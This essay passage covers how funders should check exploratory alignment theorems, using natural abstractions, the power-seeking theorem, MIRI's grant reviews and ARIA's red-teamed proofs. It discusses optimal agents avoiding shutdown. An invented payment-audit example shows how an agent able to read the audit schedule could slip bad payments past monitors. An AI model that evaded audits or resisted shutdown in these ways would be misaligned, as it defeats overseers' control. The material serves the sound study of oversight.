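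One contributor to *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* objected that the proposed discipline already existed as applied mathematics. Jaffe and Quinn explained in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that they were addressing mathematicians, and physicists who want their work to count as mathematics, which is a narrower audience than some critics supposed. Alignment researchers who call a result a theorem are in much the same position as those physicists.

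The best-known reply came from William Thurston, a topologist they had criticised by name. They had written that he never fully published the proof of his "geometrization theorem", and that this claim became a roadblock for many people. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston answered that he did have a complete proof, which he had checked at length and which had withstood other people's scrutiny. He had found it hard to communicate. He could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes, but specialists in analysis needed an hour's lecture first, and with other parts it was the other way round.

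Thurston also disagreed about what mathematicians are trying to produce, which in his view is human understanding, with theorems only a part of it. Early in his career he proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published the most important ones in the conventional way. Within a couple of years people were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out", although many interesting questions remained. Thurston blamed this partly on his papers, which recorded his conclusions but not the background a newcomer would need. A field can therefore lose researchers even when its proofs are correct and published. He feared that dividing mathematicians into speculators and provers would encourage people to keep measuring progress in theorems.

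Thurston thought that people are poor at verifying formal correctness but good at noticing where an argument might be weak. He was describing how specialists who talk to one another keep their subject reliable, not asking for lower standards, and his description seems right. But a funder or a safety-case reviewer is usually an outsider who reads one paper and doesn't hear those conversations, so Jaffe and Quinn's labels are more useful to them. Thurston's standard is better for deciding whether an exploratory result deserves funding, because it is based on what the result would help people understand.

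### The Telephone theorem

John Wentworth's natural abstractions programme had no such labels, and in 2023 other alignment researchers disagreed about how much its theorems had established.

The programme's central hypothesis is that very different minds learn to summarise the world in similar ways. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but people track its speed, temperature and perhaps weight, and Wentworth expects an AI system would too. He thinks this is because such quantities are *redundant*, meaning that they can be worked out from many separate parts of the gear. Any small patch shows how fast the gear is turning, but the exact motion of one atom reveals almost nothing about an atom on the far side. If he is right, researchers might be able to find familiar human concepts inside a neural network and direct an AI system towards them.

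The Telephone theorem is one of the programme's early results, named after the game in which people pass a whispered message along a line. Suppose the message is a name and a "yes" or "no". Everyone repeats the name correctly, but each person reverses the yes or no 10% of the time. The tenth person still has the right name, but has the right answer only 55% of the time, little better than tossing a coin.

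To state the theorem, write X₀ for the original message and X₁, X₂ and so on for what each person passes on, where each depends only on the one before. Let

fₜ = P(X₀ | Xₜ)

be everything that someone who hears Xₜ can infer about the original. The theorem is that fₜ settles down as t grows, so that people far along the line can all infer nearly the same things.

The proof uses the amount of information that Xₜ carries about X₀. This amount can't increase from one person to the next, because nobody has another source, and it can't fall below zero, so it levels off. Once it has almost levelled off, an early person knows almost nothing about the original that a later person doesn't, and their conclusions nearly agree.

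### What Chan, Lang and Jenner found

Wentworth had published only a sketch of the Telephone theorem's proof. In 2023, about a year and a half later, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote it out in full, along with the proof of a second theorem from the programme. The Telephone theorem held up. They also divided the programme into nine claims and found that the theorems supported very few of them.

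The table uses the whispering game to show how little follows from the Telephone theorem.

| Tempting conclusion | Why it doesn't follow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distant parts of a system affect each other only through a small summary | The theorem puts no limit on the summary's size | If everyone repeats a 1,000-word message perfectly, the "summary" is the whole message |
| Only information that people copy exactly can survive | The errors may shrink along the line | If the first person makes an error 10% of the time, the second 1%, the third 0.1% and so on, the answer at the far end is still right 89% of the time |
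| The theorem identifies what is useful at everyday distances | It covers only the limit of an endless line | If each person makes an error 0.1% of the time, the hundredth still has the right answer 91% of the time, although the answer eventually disappears |
| Two minds with the same information could understand each other | The theorem measures information, not how hard it is to use | Someone scrambles the message with a code that is easy to apply and practically impossible to reverse |

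Wentworth had drawn the first conclusion, and one of his summaries suggested the second. The third is also a problem for the gear example. The gear's speed matters to somebody standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distances doesn't identify it as a useful summary.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that whether something counts as redundant can depend on how someone chooses to describe the system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a wall. Their positions share information, since either one reveals which side the other is on. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in their example those two quantities share no information. Wentworth replied that physics favours some descriptions, because things mostly affect what is near them. The three weren't convinced,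 because physicists use the centre of mass all the time.

They concluded that people should judge the hypothesis mainly by examples and experiments, and not treat the theorems as significant evidence for it. They also worried that no major experiment had appeared almost two years after Wentworth announced a plan to test the hypothesis.

### Wentworth's defence and Soares's review

Wentworth agreed with much of this. He admitted he had been overexcited when he made one of the stronger claims, and said he was already working on finite distances. But he defended the sketches, arguing that researchers should add formality only when they have found the right formal setting. He thought a complete proof in the wrong setting is easier to defend but doesn't bring anyone closer to the truth, and that academic incentives push people towards such proofs.

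Wentworth has a point about proofs, since the full proof of the Telephone theorem didn't help readers with finite distances, where the interesting questions are. But stating precisely what a theorem implies takes much less work than proving it. He could have written the first two columns of the table above in an hour, without waiting for the right setting. Chan, Lang and Jenner sympathized with his view of formality, but said his posts had given them the impression that a large part of the theory was finished.

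Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was harsher. He had questioned Wentworth at length and found that one of the programme's theorems worked only with infinitely many variables, and that the finite cases didn't approach the infinite one. He asked what the theorem could tell anyone about a concept like "window", since there are only finitely many windows.

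Soares made the most progress on a claim he could reduce to a two-person example. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents are, partly because a market can pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose Alice and Bob form a market, and somebody offers them a trade in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. Alice refuses. Bob then refuses the reverse trade. If they had accepted both, each would be $2 richer. Soares pointed out that a sufficiently capable Alice and Bob would accept both, or would agree beforehand to share whatever they gained. He had made the point several times in abstract terms without persuading Wentworth, who, according to Soares, changed his mind once he understood the example.

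People also disagreed about whether Wentworth had oversold his results. One colleague, who asked about his progress every month or two, had always heard that the mathematics was merely suggestive and didn't feel misled. Soares had heard similar caveats and still thought the written claims went too far. Wentworth later said that their discussions took place when his own estimate of how widely the mathematics applied was at a peak. The colleague's experience fits Thurston's account, in which the people around a researcher know which results are solid, but readers who had only the posts needed the labels to tell.

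A funder who applied the three tests in 2023 would have found that the question was good, since even the critics thought it important, but that the definitions were unsettled and the next step was overdue. These results would have justified funding an experiment, or a version of the theory that works at finite distances, but not more theorems about infinite distances. Lorell later repaired the natural latents theorem after its first proof failed, and that theorem at least applies to finite systems and quantifies the errors.

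### What the power-seeking theorem requires

Turner and colleagues proved their theorem more fully and stated it more carefully, but people have used it for a more demanding purpose.

Suppose an agent that maximises its long-run average reward has two groups of long-run outcomes, D and D′. For example, D might contain the outcomes in which it keeps running, and D′ might contain only shutdown. The theorem has two conditions. Swapping some pairs of states must turn every outcome in D′ into one in D, so that D contains a copy of D′. And D and D′ must have no states in common with any other outcome that could be the best one. Then, for every way R of assigning rewards to states,

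number of rearrangements of R in which only D contains a best outcome ≥ number in which only D′ does

This is what "most reward functions" means in the paper. A tie doesn't count for either side.

Suppose a robot can shut down, or stay on and work in room B or room C for ever. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in three ways. Staying on is strictly better when shutdown gets the 0, and the two options tie in the other two arrangements, so shutdown is never strictly better. If the rewards are all different, staying on is strictly better in four of the six arrangements, as in the model of hoarding. With 999 rooms instead of two, that rises to 99.9% of arrangements.

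The theorem requires the copy to be exact. Suppose the floors are slippery, so the robot spends 10% of its time in the room it didn't choose. Neither working outcome is then a copy of shutdown, because shutdown involves a single state and each working outcome mixes two. Let the rewards for shutdown and the two rooms be 0, 9.5 and 10, in any order. If shutdown gets 9.5 or 10, the robot can average at most 9 by staying on. Shutdown is therefore the better choice in four of the six arrangements, and the theorem's conclusion is false for this robot.

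However, 0, 9.5 and 10 are unusual rewards. If the three rewards are drawn at random from between 0 and 1, staying on still wins 63% of the time, compared with 67% on a dry floor. The exact theorem no longer applies, so nobody can rely on it here, but the small drop matters little to a researcher who only wanted to know whether the tendency was worth studying. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy, and they hoped for future work on groups of outcomes that are only nearly similar.

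The theorem also doesn't imply that optimal agents always seek power. The paper defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average over many possible goals. An appendix describes a junction where one action keeps three final outcomes reachable and another keeps only two. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so the first action leads to more power. But the second action is a shorter route to its two outcomes and is optimal two times out of three.

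### How the theorem became evidence about real AI

Turner and colleagues wrote partly in reply to people who thought that worries about power-seeking came from imagining machines as human. Their theorem is a good answer because the tendency to seek power appears in a model that contains nothing like a human instinct, so anthropomorphism can't be the only possible source of the worry. One model is enough to support that conclusion, however unrealistic it is.

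A claim about real systems needs much more checking. The paper includes cautions about optimal agents and warns that there is no formal account of when a power-seeking agent would disempower others. But its discussion section goes well beyond the theorem. It suggests that people might be unable to switch off a misbehaving agent, and conjectures that optimal agents with a long enough outlook tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. A reader could find support in the paper for either a cautious or a bold use of the theorem.

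Thorstad examines Joe Carlsmith's bold argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In outline, the argument has six steps: (1) powerful AI agents will be possible; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive; (4) some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost control entirely; and (6) that will be a catastrophe. Theorems about power-seeking matter mainly to steps 3 and 4.

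Suppose a forecaster gives each of the other five steps an 80% chance, assuming that the steps before it hold, and gives the fourth step 20%. Her estimate of the overall risk is about 7%. If the theorem persuades her to raise the fourth step to 60%, her estimate rises to about 20%. The theorem has then added 13 percentage points to her estimate of existential risk, so she is relying on it far more than a researcher does when using it to choose a project.

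Thorstad doubts that it can support so much. He distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse:

1. Power would help an agent achieve many different goals.
2. Many agents would pursue power.
3. Many agents would pursue it so far that they permanently disempowered humanity.

He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. The argument needs the third claim, but Turner and colleagues come closest to the second, and mainly for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. This seems to be his strongest objection, because it would hold even if real systems met every assumption of the theorem.

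His objection about designers is nearly as strong. Developers choose rewards deliberately, so some rearrangements are much more likely than others. In the building with 999 rooms, only one arrangement in 1,000 gives shutdown the highest reward. If all arrangements were equally likely, the robot would prefer to stay on 99.9% of the time. But if a developer wants it to shut down when its work is finished and gets the rewards right 90% of the time, that chance falls to 10%. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't show how hard it is.

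Two of his other objections are less convincing. He complains that such theorems use simple models from reinforcement learning, which capture only part of human thinking, to describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity. But the theorem is about which actions earn the most reward, and those actions don't depend on how sophisticated the agent's thinking is. The better question is whether a trained system maximises any reward function. He also objects that these theorems consider agents without much moral motivation. A reward function can give morally wrong outcomes a low score, so for this theorem the objection is another one about how likely developers are to choose such a function.

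His remaining objection is that some of the threats in these models may have simple technical fixes, such as a power switch the robot can't reach.

Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 version also covers agents that aren't optimal. It depends on whether someone can *retarget* the agent, meaning that changing a setting such as its reward function changes what it pursues. Suppose the robot with two rooms and a dry floor chooses the better option 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. Averaged over the six arrangements, it stays on 60% of the time, compared with 67% for an optimal robot and 50% for one that tosses a coin. The tendency to stay on is weaker, but it doesn't require the robot to be optimal. The counting is the same, though, so the objection about designers still applies. Turner therefore seems right to prefer the newer theorem, but using it in a risk estimate would require evidence about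 what developers choose.

### Four cheap checks

The errors in these two cases were mostly in the definitions and conclusions, and people found them without expensive tools. Four checks would have caught most of them:

1. Work through the smallest case that isn't trivial. Soares used two traders, and the robot needs only three states. If nobody can construct a small example, either the theorem needs something infinite or nobody understands it yet.
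2. Spend an afternoon looking for a counterexample, mainly by breaking one assumption at a time. The slippery floor took one change and six arrangements. The aim is to find out which assumptions the result depends on, and whether it fails gradually or all at once.
3. Ask one person outside the project to explain the result back in their own words. Where the explanation differs from the theorem, other readers will probably make the same mistake.
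4. List the claims that the theorem doesn't support, beginning with the ones its author would most like to be true.

At £600 a day, the £1,750 that a check was worth for the pilot grant pays for almost three days' work, which should be enough for all four. None of them establishes that the proof is correct, but that is acceptable for an exploratory result if the author says so.

The fourth check is the most useful later, because its list can stay attached to the result. Someone checking the power-seeking theorem might write that it gives no probability that a real system avoids shutdown, doesn't cover environments where the copy is inexact, and doesn't show that power-seeking agents would harm anyone. A forecaster who read the first item would know not to treat 99.9% of rearrangements as a 99.9% risk.

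### Signs that a result has changed its use

Nobody announces that an exploratory result has become evidence. The theorem stays the same, its author may have moved on, and the person who cites it may think of it as background. The test of removing the theorem and seeing which decision changes will settle a doubtful case, but someone first has to suspect that there is one. These signs should prompt a fresh check:

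| Sign | Example | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions disappear | "Optimal policies in certain environments" becomes "AI systems" | The formal statement |
| A count becomes a probability | "Most reward functions" becomes "probably" | Whether the cases are equally likely in practice |
| Somebody changes a number because of it | A forecaster raises one step of a risk estimate from 20% to 60% | Whether the theorem is about that step or a weaker claim |
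| Somebody stops doing something because of it | A company cancels its shutdown tests | The proof and every assumption, as for a guarantee |
| Another proof relies on it | A paper cites a sketch as an established step | The proof |

Jaffe and Quinn recognized the danger in the last row. They were happy for authors to cite speculative work as inspiration, but wanted special care when a supposedly rigorous proof relied on it.

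Results from the natural abstractions programme could easily come to be used as evidence in this way. Suppose a company builds a monitor to detect the concept of deception inside its AI system. In its safety case, the company claims that the concept must be there in a recognisable form because different minds learn the same abstractions, and it cites the Telephone theorem. The theorem would then be part of a guarantee. A reviewer could reject this argument without reading the proof, because the third and fourth rows of the earlier table show that the theorem covers only an infinite limit and doesn't establish that one mind could recognise another's concepts. The company would need to test the monitor on systems that it knows to be deceptive.

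Whoever puts a result to a new use should be responsible for having it checked again, because the author can't follow every citation. They should also find out what earlier readers checked. Ten people may have read a theorem for ideas and liked it without any of them checking the proof or asking whether its assumptions hold for a real system.

A theorem that fails the stricter check may still be good enough for its original use. A reviewer should remove the power-seeking theorem from a safety case for the robot on the slippery floor, but a researcher studying how robots respond to an off switch can keep using it.

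## Setting grant terms and research plans by the use made of a result

A funder can include the checks a theorem needs in the grant terms, and decide in advance what would make her stop, continue or reassess.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, considered giving $1.5m a year to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose mathematical research aims to reduce risks from advanced AI. MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months. Four were about "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The other was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

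Two of the funder's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were outside reviewers. A programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. No outsider reviewed the newest result, on "logical induction", because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential.

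*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reproduces the email that gave the outside reviewers and the advisers different questions. The outside reviewers judged whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were, how hard they were to get, and how much they improved understanding of the subject. The advisers judged how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and how useful more work like this would be in addressing AI risk. This was a sensible division, since an expert in probability can judge a proof without having an opinion about AI risk.

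Most reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' impression by comparing the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. The paper on self-reasoning programs was an exception, and one of the others got very mixed reviews. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Some still thought versions of it could have significant value. Paul Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

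Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, though it thought one could argue for any figure from zero to $1.5m a year. Its reasons included that it was unsure of its own assessment and that MIRI had done early work to draw attention to the alignment problem.

One outside reviewer also found gaps in a proof in a paper on prediction. The paper's main theorem relied on a lemma, whose proof applied an inequality that holds for a fixed number to a random one. For example, the chance that two dice total 10 or more is one in six, but if you set the target after rolling, to whatever total came up, the dice always reach it. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be fixed with considerable effort.

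Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He now agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and one of the paper's authors published clarifications of other steps the reviewer had questioned. His reply doesn't mention the random number, for which the reviewer had suggested a repair. Anyone wanting to rely on the theorem would need to find out whether somebody had made that repair.

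Soares also thought that reviewing the papers one at a time missed their point. One gave a method that respected logical relationships between statements, and another gave a method that learned from patterns. He wrote that neither was very interesting alone, but that the simplest versions of the two were incompatible, and trying to combine them had led to logical induction. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned before the review that the most useful ideas would be simple enough for a reviewer to think "I could have thought of that". Soares and Yudkowsky were right that difficulty is a poor measure of an exploratory result. But the advisers had also considered relevance, and most still weren't convinced.

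### The reviewer who changed the decision

The next grant came sooner than planned. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records an award of $3.75m over three years. Open Philanthropy explains that it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. Its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical on balance, but it now had a more robust case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in the area, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

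One review can reasonably outweigh many. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If that was right, their lack of enthusiasm was weak evidence against progress. Suppose a reviewer is enthusiastic 20% of the time when a team has made real progress and 10% of the time when it hasn't. A funder who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of real progress should drop only to 47% after one unimpressed review, but rise to 67% after one enthusiastic review.

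The funder also needs to know how many people she asked. If ten independent reviewers read the result and exactly one is enthusiastic, her estimate should fall to 41%. She can't simply add the 2016 reviewers to the count, because most of them had read older papers. But if she keeps asking until somebody is enthusiastic, she should write down everyone she asked.

### Why ARIA changed its plans

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started with a more ambitious goal. According to Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifiably safe "gatekeeper".

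According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, the plan included an £18m award for a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning. Up to five teams received funding for three and a half months to write full proposals. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the award.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives the reason in an interview with David Dalrymple, then the programme's director. Frontier AI had progressed faster than he expected, so he thought many of the capabilities would soon arrive without a dedicated team. He had already decided that ARIA would probably select nobody, but stopping the process so late hadn't occurred to him until a colleague suggested it.

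Ammann, who succeeded him, also cites the speed of AI progress and reports that the £18m went to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

ARIA changed course because its forecasts about AI progress and international politics had turned out to be wrong. It didn't report a flaw in a proof or an impossibility result against safety guarantees, and it put more money into the mathematical tools. A grant should list forecasts like these along with the mathematical assumptions, and name who is monitoring them. Dalrymple wouldn't have needed his colleague's suggestion if there had been a written condition for stopping.

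### Proofs with a paid opponent

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cyber-defence projects, published in May with £20m in funding, is closer to what a guarantee needs. "Blue teams" build security-critical software and produce machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, and a separate "red team" tries to break the software. Each cycle takes eight weeks: six for building and proving, one for attacks, and one for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The red team can watch the work throughout the building phase, so it starts the attack week with some knowledge of the software.

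The attackers look for problems that a proof can miss, such as an incomplete specification, an overlooked kind of attack or a false assumption. One of the call's examples is software that decides which devices may join a private network. The proof would cover how devices join, change keys and lose access, but would assume that the encryption works and that the system issuing identities is trustworthy. ARIA requires applicants to state such assumptions and to publish their specifications and proofs.

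The call also leaves attacks that trick employees or tamper with suppliers outside the scope of its proofs, and it estimates that purely technical attacks account for only 30–40% of the total cost. A company that cut staff training because its software had a proof would be relying on the proof to stop attacks it doesn't cover.

The red team has a budget of £2–3m, 10–15% of the £20m, and its contract is with ARIA rather than with the teams it attacks. A week without a successful attack is still only modest evidence, as XCB's history shows. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, it has since funded eight projects with £22m, but the page doesn't yet include any red-team results.

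### Grant terms for each use

For an exploratory result, the funder should start with a small grant tied to a named question. Suppose a £300,000 project has a 30% chance of success, and success would be worth £600,000. Funding it all at once loses £120,000 on average. The funder could instead pay £50,000 to answer the question first, and pay the other £250,000 only if the answer is encouraging. She gains £55,000 on average if the answer perfectly separates promising projects from hopeless ones, or £20,000 if a fifth of the hopeless projects also get an encouraging answer.

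The question should be one that could be answered either way. For the researcher who studies hoarding, it might be whether a purchasing agent leaves more supplies unbought when it can carry unspent money over to the next day than when the money expires at midnight. Open Philanthropy's conditions for renewing MIRI's grant after two years were much looser. It wanted a stronger case for the relevance of the research, impressive results from a newer agenda, or some other new positive impact. Those conditions may be reasonable for an organisation with many activities, but they wouldn't help a funder decide whether one theorem had led to anything useful.

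A funder who plans to close a programme because of an impossibility result should first pay for an audit of the theorem's assumptions. She should also keep a small budget for finding ways around the theorem, and give it to people who want it to be avoidable. The team that lost its funding is an obvious choice, provided that somebody else judges its claims.

The closed programme described earlier was worth £250,000 a year, and there was a 5% chance that the theorem was wrong or didn't apply. Suppose that spending £10,000 a year for ten years on a search for errors raises the yearly chance of exposing one from 5% to 15%. If there is an error, the expected time until it is exposed falls from 20 years to about nine, which saves about £2.7m. Given the 5% chance of an error, the search is worth about £134,000 and costs at most £100,000.

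When she closes the programme, she should set a date for a review. If an assumption concerns what AI systems can do, a year is probably long enough to wait, since ARIA's forecasts were out of date in less than two years. The review can wait much longer for an assumption such as the conservation of energy.

A guarantee needs checkers who are independent of its authors, and the funder should pay them directly. The fee should be the same whether or not they find an error, because a checker who finds nothing may still have done the work properly. The funder should add a bonus for a confirmed counterexample.

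Nobody should rely on the guarantee until there is evidence for its assumptions. The funder can't enforce this alone, because any company can cite a published theorem. But she can require the paper to list its untested assumptions on the first page, and the reviewer who approves the system can refuse to accept the theorem without evidence for them.

### A record that stays with the result

The terms are easier to follow if each result has a one-page record. The invented example below begins with a researcher who wonders whether a company could read a random sample of its agent's payments instead of all of them.

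The researcher claims that if each payment has a 10% chance of being audited, the chance that an agent gets n bad payments past the auditors is at most 0.9^n. The proof multiplies together each payment's chance of escaping an audit. In March the result is only a reason to try random audits. A colleague works through an example and finds that the proof is right but the researcher's summary is wrong. She had written that ten bad payments would get the agent caught, but 0.9^10 is about 35%, so the agent would escape about a third of the time.

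In June the finance director cites the result in a proposal to stop reading nine payments in ten. This is a new use, so the company keeps reading every payment and pays for more checks of the result. The red team soon finds that the server chooses each day's audits in the morning, by order number, and that the agent can read the list. An agent could put its bad payments under order numbers that aren't on the list and never be caught. The company changes the server to decide whether to audit each payment only after the agent has submitted it.

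The auditors aren't perfect either. The red team plants 100 examples of each of four kinds of bad payment, and the auditors recognise only 60 of the hardest kind. That is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 50%, so the researcher replaces 0.9^n with 0.95^n.

| Entry | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Exploratory: are random audits worth a trial? | Guarantee: can the company stop reading every payment? |
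| Exact statement | If every payment has an independent 10% chance of an audit, and auditors recognise every bad payment, the chance that n bad payments all escape is at most 0.9^n | The same, except that auditors have at least a 50% chance of recognising any bad payment they read, and the limit is 0.95^n |
| Checks done, and by whom | Proof and one example: a colleague, one hour | Proof: a paid mathematician from another university. Statement: the safety reviewer. Attacks and planted payments: the red team |
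| Open assumptions | The agent can't predict the audits; auditors recognise every bad payment | The agent won't find a fifth kind of bad payment that is harder to recognise; nobody gives it access to the server's choices |
| Permitted reliance | Pay for a £20,000 trial, and keep reading every payment | Read one payment in ten for this agent, with the £100 gate in place, if the agent waits for each audit and the company can afford to lose £9,000 |
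| Events that reopen the question | Anyone proposes to read fewer payments because of the result | A new version of the agent; new auditors; a change to the server; an undetected bad payment; or 12 months |

The £9,000 comes from the exact statement. The chance that 90 bad payments all escape the audit is just under 1%, and the gate limits each to £100. If the company can't afford that loss, it should audit more of the payments.

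The last entry in the March column is the most important. Without it, the finance director's proposal would probably have been approved based on an hour's check. The record also shows that the conclusion weakened, since the chance of escape falls below 1% after 44 bad payments under the original statement and after 90 under the revised one.

### Finding checkers and discouraging overstatement

Qualified reviewers are scarce. Open Philanthropy found only one outside reviewer for the paper on self-reasoning programs. It helps if a funder hires a specialist to check the proof and someone closer to the field to check the assumptions. The reviewer who found the gaps in MIRI's lemma also recommended a standard method that, according to Soares, fails on an example in the paper itself. Even if the reviewer misunderstood the paper's purpose, the criticism of the proof was still useful.

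People close to the field are often close to the authors too. Christiano had worked with MIRI, so Open Philanthropy asked mainly for results by newer staff, to avoid older work that he might have helped with. The funder suggested that his optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the problem, but a sceptic could attribute it to his familiarity with the people. His verdict alone can't settle which explanation is right, though his reasons might if other people could read them.

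When Dunja asked about the criteria for the 2017 grant in *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, the reply was that the assessment relied largely on the expert reviewer's reasoning, and that the funder didn't have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. A reviewer may have good grounds for staying anonymous, as the outside reviewers did in 2016. But if the reasons are secret too, the next funder can't tell what the reviewer checked and has to pay for the same work again. The contract should require reviewers to let the funder publish their reasons, with or without their names.

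The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, could face a similar problem. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced its first grants, to 60 projects, in February 2026. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* describes a package of money, computing power and mentoring from the institute's scientists, with no separate terms for theory. Mentoring is useful for exploratory work, but a mentor who has helped with a proof shouldn't later be its independent checker. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic also support the project, and any of them might want to cite its theorems in a safety case.

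Authors have an incentive to overstate their results if their next grant depends on them. ARIA tries to discourage this by turning down projects whose security claims are "vague, inflated, or poorly scoped", and it considers applicants' honesty about the limits of their proofs. A funder can also ask authors to predict their reviews, as Open Philanthropy did. Soares made a modest prediction for the paper with the flawed lemma, giving a 35% chance that an outside reviewer would call it bad and an 8% chance that the reviewer would call it good. Over several grants, such predictions would show which authors judge their own work accurately.

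The grant should also protect a team that reports its own mistake. Suppose admitting an error would cost the team a £100,000 renewal, and a checker has a 30% chance of finding the error anyway. Under these terms, a team that keeps quiet has a 70% chance of keeping the renewal, which is worth £70,000 on average. The funder could instead promise to pay for the repair, or for work on a new question if the theorem is false.
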